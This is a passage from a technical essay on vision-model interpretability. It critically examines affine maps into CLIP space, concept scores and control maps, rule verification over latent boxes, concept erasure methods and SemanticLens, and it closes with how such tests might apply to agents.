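Here, tr is the sum of the variances along all dimensions. Although R² is 1, the map lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.07 for the gripper and raises it from 1 to 1.41 for the arm.

The search for CLIP-blind pairs suggests a way to find lost distinctions without a list of variables. The engineer searches recorded states for pairs that are far apart in the latent space but close together after mapping, keeps those in which the policy chose different actions, and inspects the frames. If the two frames look different, the target or the map omits a visible difference. If they look the same, the latents probably differ in something that no single frame shows, such as speed or the memory of an earlier room, and the remedy is a different target rather than a better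 fit.

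## From a concept score to a claim about the model

Suppose the mapped latent of a ship photograph scores high for "water", and someone concludes that the classifier recognises ships partly by the water around them. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The mapped latent resembles CLIP's own embedding of the photograph.
2. Such an embedding scores high for "water" because the photograph shows water.
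3. The classifier's latent therefore represents water.
4. The classifier therefore uses water to recognise ships.

Held-out R² supports the first claim only on average, and the claim can fail for a single photograph. When Mangal and colleagues gave CLIP's zero-shot classifier the mapped latent for a photograph of a plane, it labelled the plane a ship. The second claim fails when the score is high for another reason, such as a vague phrase or an error by CLIP. Photographs labelled for whether they show water are enough to check the second claim.

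### Water inferred from ships

The third claim is harder to establish, because a map can compute a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a latent contains a single number s, which is 1 for ships and 0 for everything else. Half of the images used for fitting show ships. Water appears in 90% of the ship images and 5% of the others. If one coordinate of the target is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, least squares gives

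$$\text{predicted water}=0.05+0.85\,s$$

R² for this coordinate is 0.72, and the AUROC for telling images with water from images without it is 0.93. These scores don't establish that the latent represents water, because it appears to respond to ships instead. A ship in a dry dock gets 0.90, the same as a ship at sea, while a lake without ships gets 0.05. Among images of ships, the AUROC for detecting water is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

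The score s could be said to represent water in a loose sense, because knowing s lets us make a good guess about whether water is present. But in that sense s also represents harbours, masts and sailors, so we can no longer tell from the claim which features the encoder detects.

Research on stitched networks also shows that a map can succeed without similar representations. Moayeri and colleagues had inferred from their successful affine maps that diverse models represent images similarly. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They also successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet. If each class has its own cluster of noise, the trained stitching layer only has to send each cluster to a place that the rest of the network assigns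 to the right class.

Researchers often train stitching layers on the final task, which rewards any solution that gives the right labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours matching the two representations directly, as the affine maps into CLIP do. Direct matching is a stricter test, but it can still make a model appear to represent concepts it doesn't. If a model's representation were just one cluster of noise per class, least squares would send the "truck" cluster to the average CLIP embedding of a truck. That embedding presumably scores high for "wheels", so the model would appear to represent wheels.

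*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes such failures to ordinary stitching, which ignores what each model is insensitive to. For example, one classifier might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water. A map between them can work on ordinary photographs, and the difference appears only when someone alters the water and checks which latents change.

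### Control maps

A control map is a second map, fitted the same way but without something the real map might depend on. If the control's concept scores are equally good, the real map's scores are not evidence for whatever the control lacked.

| Control | What it removes | If its scores are just as good |
|---|---|---|
| Pair each latent with a random image's embedding | Any link between latent and image | The test is faulty |
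| Pair each latent with another image of the same class | Everything except the class | The scores reflect only the class |
| Use the same encoder before training | Everything the encoder learned | Training did not make the concept easier to read |

The ordinary shuffle is a weak control. It makes the covariance between latents and embeddings close to zero, so the map sends everything to roughly the average embedding, and almost any real map will beat it. Shuffling within classes is much more demanding. The covariance that determines the map splits into two parts,

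$$C_{yz}=C_{yz}^{\text{between}}+C_{yz}^{\text{within}}$$

where the first comes from differences between class averages and the second from differences among images of one class. Shuffling within classes removes the second part on average and leaves the first. In the ship example the real map and this control would be identical, which would expose the "water" score.

Even with random weights, a convolutional network's output depends on the image, and a linear map may recover colours or coarse textures from it. If the trained and untrained encoders scored equally well for "red", the score could not be attributed to training, though the information may still be present in the trained encoder's output. Neither Mangal and colleagues nor Canizales and colleagues report any of these three controls for their affine maps.

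Images that separate a concept from what usually appears with it test the claim more directly. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to replace the sea around ships with white, dirt or grass, and to remove similar context from pictures of deer, cars and frogs. The classifiers still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original class, and the removed concepts kept positive scores.

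They conclude that vision encoders infer concepts from context, and that the classifications stayed correct because the required concepts were still in the latents. A simpler explanation is that the classifier recognised the ship itself, and the score for "sea" followed from "ship". If the score comes through a fitted map, the inference could also have happened in the map. Either way, a positive score for "sea" doesn't show that the encoder detected any sea.

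### Rules about trucks

Mangal and colleagues turned concept scores into rules that a computer can check. Their specification language has two basic statements, which users combine with "not", "and" and "or". One says that the classifier predicts a certain class. The other, the strength predicate, says that an image scores higher for one concept than for another. A rule for trucks is

$$\text{predict(truck)}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{wheels}>\text{ears}$$

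Whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the mapped latent should have a higher cosine similarity with "wheels" than with "ears". A longer rule requires the classifier to predict "truck" or "car" for any image that has metal and wheels but no ears. An image "has" a concept if that concept outscores a list of irrelevant ones.

The mapped latent's length doesn't affect a strength predicate. With the concept vectors scaled to length one, the condition in the first rule is

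$$(Wz+b)\cdot(c_{\text{wheels}}-c_{\text{ears}})>0$$

This is a flat boundary in CLIP's space and, because the map is affine, also in the ResNet18's.

The rules come from 18 labelled attributes in RIVAL10, so no experts were needed. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 strength predicates for trucks, and the ten classes together have 522.

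On test photographs of trucks, CLIP's own embeddings satisfied most of these predicates at high rates, except the predicates involving "text". The mapped ResNet18 latents showed a similar pattern, and Mangal and colleagues take this as evidence that the map is good. But a map that sent every truck to the average truck embedding would probably do just as well, so we can't conclude from these rates that the ResNet18 detects wheels.

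They also tried to prove the rules for whole regions of the latent space. Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the ResNet18's 512 latent values. The classifier's final layer is linear, so "predicts truck", like the strength predicate, can be written as linear conditions. A solver can therefore search the box in seconds for a latent that the classifier labels "truck" but that scores at least as high for "ears" as for "wheels". If no such latent exists, the rule holds throughout the box; otherwise, the solver finds the largest margin by which a latent in the box breaks it.

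Boxes contain many latents that no photograph produces. Suppose two trucks have the latents (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the score for "wheels" minus the score for "ears" is $z_1+z_2-3$. The difference is 1 for both trucks, which satisfies the rule. The smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), where the difference is −1 and the rule fails. When each latent has 512 numbers and each class has about 2,000 training images, most of a box contains no latents from photographs.

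Mangal and colleagues checked only rules that held for over 95% of the training images. They drew one box around all the latents that the ResNet18 classified as trucks, a smaller one around the correctly classified ones, and eleven still smaller ones around groups with similar activation patterns. In the two larger boxes, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" was violated by a large margin. The smaller boxes did better overall, and different boxes satisfied different rules. Only two of the truck boxes satisfied every rule, and each contained a single latent. When they used CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found counterexamples to every rule they tried.

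Even a proof over a realistic region would not establish the fourth claim, because the rule only requires the prediction "truck" and a high score for "wheels" to occur together. If a latent stored "truck" as one number and the map computed "wheels" from it, the rule would hold even though wheels played no part in the decision. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless treat few violations as a sign that the classifier decides for the "right" reasons.

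### Representing a concept and using it

A classifier can represent a concept without using it. The ResNet18's final layer is a linear classifier for ten classes, so its prediction depends on at most nine of the latent's 512 independent directions. If the latent encoded water perfectly along one of the other 503, a probe would find it, but changing the latent along that direction would not change the prediction.

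*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument about comparisons between brains and artificial networks. Two populations of neurons can support the same readouts and still be organised differently, so the paper recommends measuring both what can be decoded from a population and how it is organised internally.

To test whether a model uses a concept, an experimenter has to change the latent and see whether the output changes. The derivative that Kim and colleagues used for "striped" and "zebra" measures the effect of a tiny change. Canizales and colleagues make a large change by mapping a classifier's latent into CLIP's space with an affine map, erasing a concept there, and mapping the result back with a second affine map. They then run the classifier's own final layer on the result. If the predicted class changes, they count the concept as necessary.

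They compared three ways of erasing a concept. With SpLiCE, they drop one word from the weighted sum and add up the rest. LEACE uses labelled examples to find an affine transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Their own method, Ortho, makes the smallest change that sets the erased concept's score to zero and keeps every other score in the vocabulary as it was:

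$$r=v-C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}(C^{\top}v-t)$$

Here v is the mapped latent, the columns of C are the concept vectors, t lists the desired scores, and + marks the pseudoinverse.

Keeping the other scores fixed can require a large edit. If "wheels" is (1, 0), "metal" is (0.6, 0.8) and the mapped latent is (0.8, 0.4), the latent's score for "metal" is 0.8. Deleting the first coordinate would reduce the "wheels" score to 0 but also lower the "metal" score to 0.32. Ortho keeps the "metal" score at 0.8 by moving the latent to (0, 1). This shift has length 1, which is longer than the original vector, and the result may not resemble any real image. If the classifier then changes its prediction, the unfamiliar input could be the cause.

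### How completely erasure works

Canizales and colleagues checked the maps and the erasure with concept activation vectors in each classifier's own latent space. The table gives the measured strength of "horns" for images in which it was initially high (0.76 for CLIP, 0.77 for the ResNet18 and 0.99 for VGG19):

| Classifier | Mapped there and back | "Horns" erased | "Wings" erased |
|---|---|---|---|
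| CLIP | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Erasing "horns" left nearly two thirds of the strength that remained after the round trip. Erasing "wings" hardly affected that strength, so the side effects were small here. They were larger in the earlier example with wheels. Erasing "wheels" lowered the concept's strength from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing the unrelated concept "ears" also lowered it, to 0.84. More than half of the apparent effect therefore had nothing to do with wheels and probably came from the two mappings.

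Canizales and colleagues report that all their checks passed. However, the check for erasure only requires the concept's strength to fall below its value after an unedited round trip, which may still be far from zero. So if erasing a concept leaves the prediction unchanged, the classifier may still be using what remains of it.

### Minimal sets of concepts

A classifier's prediction may depend on several concepts together, or any one of several may be enough. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of concept set. A set is sufficient if keeping its concepts and erasing all others in the vocabulary preserves the prediction. A set is necessary if erasing only its concepts changes the prediction. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset has the same property.

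Whether concepts are "sufficient" depends on the vocabulary. Ortho leaves in place everything the vocabulary doesn't cover, which is at least 212 dimensions when there are 300 concepts in a 512-dimensional space. Canizales and colleagues also excluded images whose predicted class stayed the same even after the whole vocabulary was erased, so their results describe only the images that the vocabulary can explain.

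Checking every combination of 300 concepts would take 2³⁰⁰ runs. The method avoids this by assuming that the final layer is monotonic: if the classifier gives its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes that prediction. Checking a set then takes only one run of the final layer, with every concept outside the set erased to test whether it is sufficient, or every concept inside it erased to test whether it is necessary.

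The monotonicity assumption often fails. When Canizales and colleagues added up to ten random concepts to sufficient sets, the sets remained sufficient in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the classifier and the images. Necessary sets stayed necessary in 72% to 94% of cases. They prove that the definition of a minimal necessary set doesn't depend on monotonicity, but some searches for these sets do. Two of their three search algorithms shrink a set by dropping one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, such a search can stop at three concepts because no two of them work together, even though one of the three would work alone.

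They applied the method to CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, ResNet18 and VGG19, using RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes. These are some of the most frequent single-concept results:

| Classifier | Images | Concept | Effect | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Frogs | "reptile" | Sufficient | 94% |
| ResNet18 | Cars | "taxi" | Sufficient | 86% |
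| ResNet18 | Cars | "civic" | Necessary | 88% |
| VGG19 | Cats | "milk" | Sufficient | 57% |
| ResNet18 | Annual crops, from above | "plate" | Sufficient | 99% |
| VGG19 | Annual crops, from above | "modest" | Sufficient | 96% |

LEACE produced the result for "civic", and Ortho produced the others. In most cases, ten or fewer sets were enough to explain all the images, and sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did. The most frequent sets mostly recurred when Canizales and colleagues split the images in half, so they do not depend on just a few images.

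That stability doesn't show that the words are right. A satellite image classifier can't be using modesty to recognise fields, so the vector for "modest" must overlap with some direction that matters to the classifier. The method reports "modest" because the word is in its vocabulary. "Taxi" and "reptile" sound sensible, but they come from the same procedure and could also be standing in for something else. Erasing random directions, with edits of the same size, would show how often a prediction changes regardless of the concept erased.

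A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts were relevant to each class. Many sets mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts, and VGG19 had the fewest plausible ones. Canizales and colleagues suggest that this may be due to VGG19's poorer maps rather than its reasoning. If so, the method can't yet distinguish a classifier that relies on irrelevant features from one that a linear map fits badly.

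### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid fitting a map. They describe single neurons by the images that activate them most:

1. **Collect.** For each neuron, find about 30 images that activate it strongly and, where possible, crop them to the part responsible.
2. **Embed.** Run the crops through CLIP's image encoder and average the embeddings, so that each neuron has one vector in CLIP's space.
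3. **Query.** Compare that vector with a phrase, after subtracting its similarity to an empty template.
4. **Measure relevance.** Trace a prediction back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it.

A method without a regression has no fitted weights that could compute "water" from "ship". Water can still affect the result through the examples, since those for a neuron that responds to hulls will include crops with water in them. Measuring relevance addresses whether the model uses a concept, which neither a concept score nor a linear probe does. A person can also look at the examples for neurons that match no phrase.

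In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found that neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people contributed to the class "ox". They then generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. When a picture contained only one of the features, its "ox" score was easy to distinguish from those of pictures of real oxen (AUROC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUROC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the pictures, so the classifier did use the context.

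A second case shows how easy it is to miss part of a concept. Dreyer and colleagues identified 40 of 512 neurons in a skin cancer detector, a VGG-16, that responded to plasters, rulers, reddish skin and similar distractions, and removed those neurons. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but adding a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless spots by more than 20 points. The remaining neurons must have carried enough of the same information to cause this drop. Only retraining on altered images made the classifier much less sensitive to the tint.

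### Tests on agents

Mangal, Canizales, Dreyer and their colleagues tested image classifiers, not agents. None of the agent experiments described earlier removed a named concept from a latent. The two that came closest were by Xie and colleagues, who shuffled the sentence scores among a robot's candidate motions, and Ricciardi and colleagues, who ran policies on latents from another agent's encoder.

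SemanticLens would have trouble describing units that store memories. In the corridor example, the frames that most activate a unit storing the memory of the key could all show an empty corridor, and CLIP would then describe the unit as "corridor". Using earlier frames would help, as it would with a fitted map.

Erasure looks more promising, because it doesn't require CLIP when the agent is in a simulator. The simulator can label each state as touching or not touching, and LEACE can use those labels to erase contact from the agent's own latents, without a map to or from CLIP. The experimenter would have to erase contact at every step, since the next frame may restore it, and run the same policy with a random direction erased as a control. If collisions increased only when contact was erased, the policy was using contact. A text query for "touching" could then be trusted to the extent that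 its scores, computed on the original latents, agreed with the simulator's labels in states where contact occurred without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occurred without contact.
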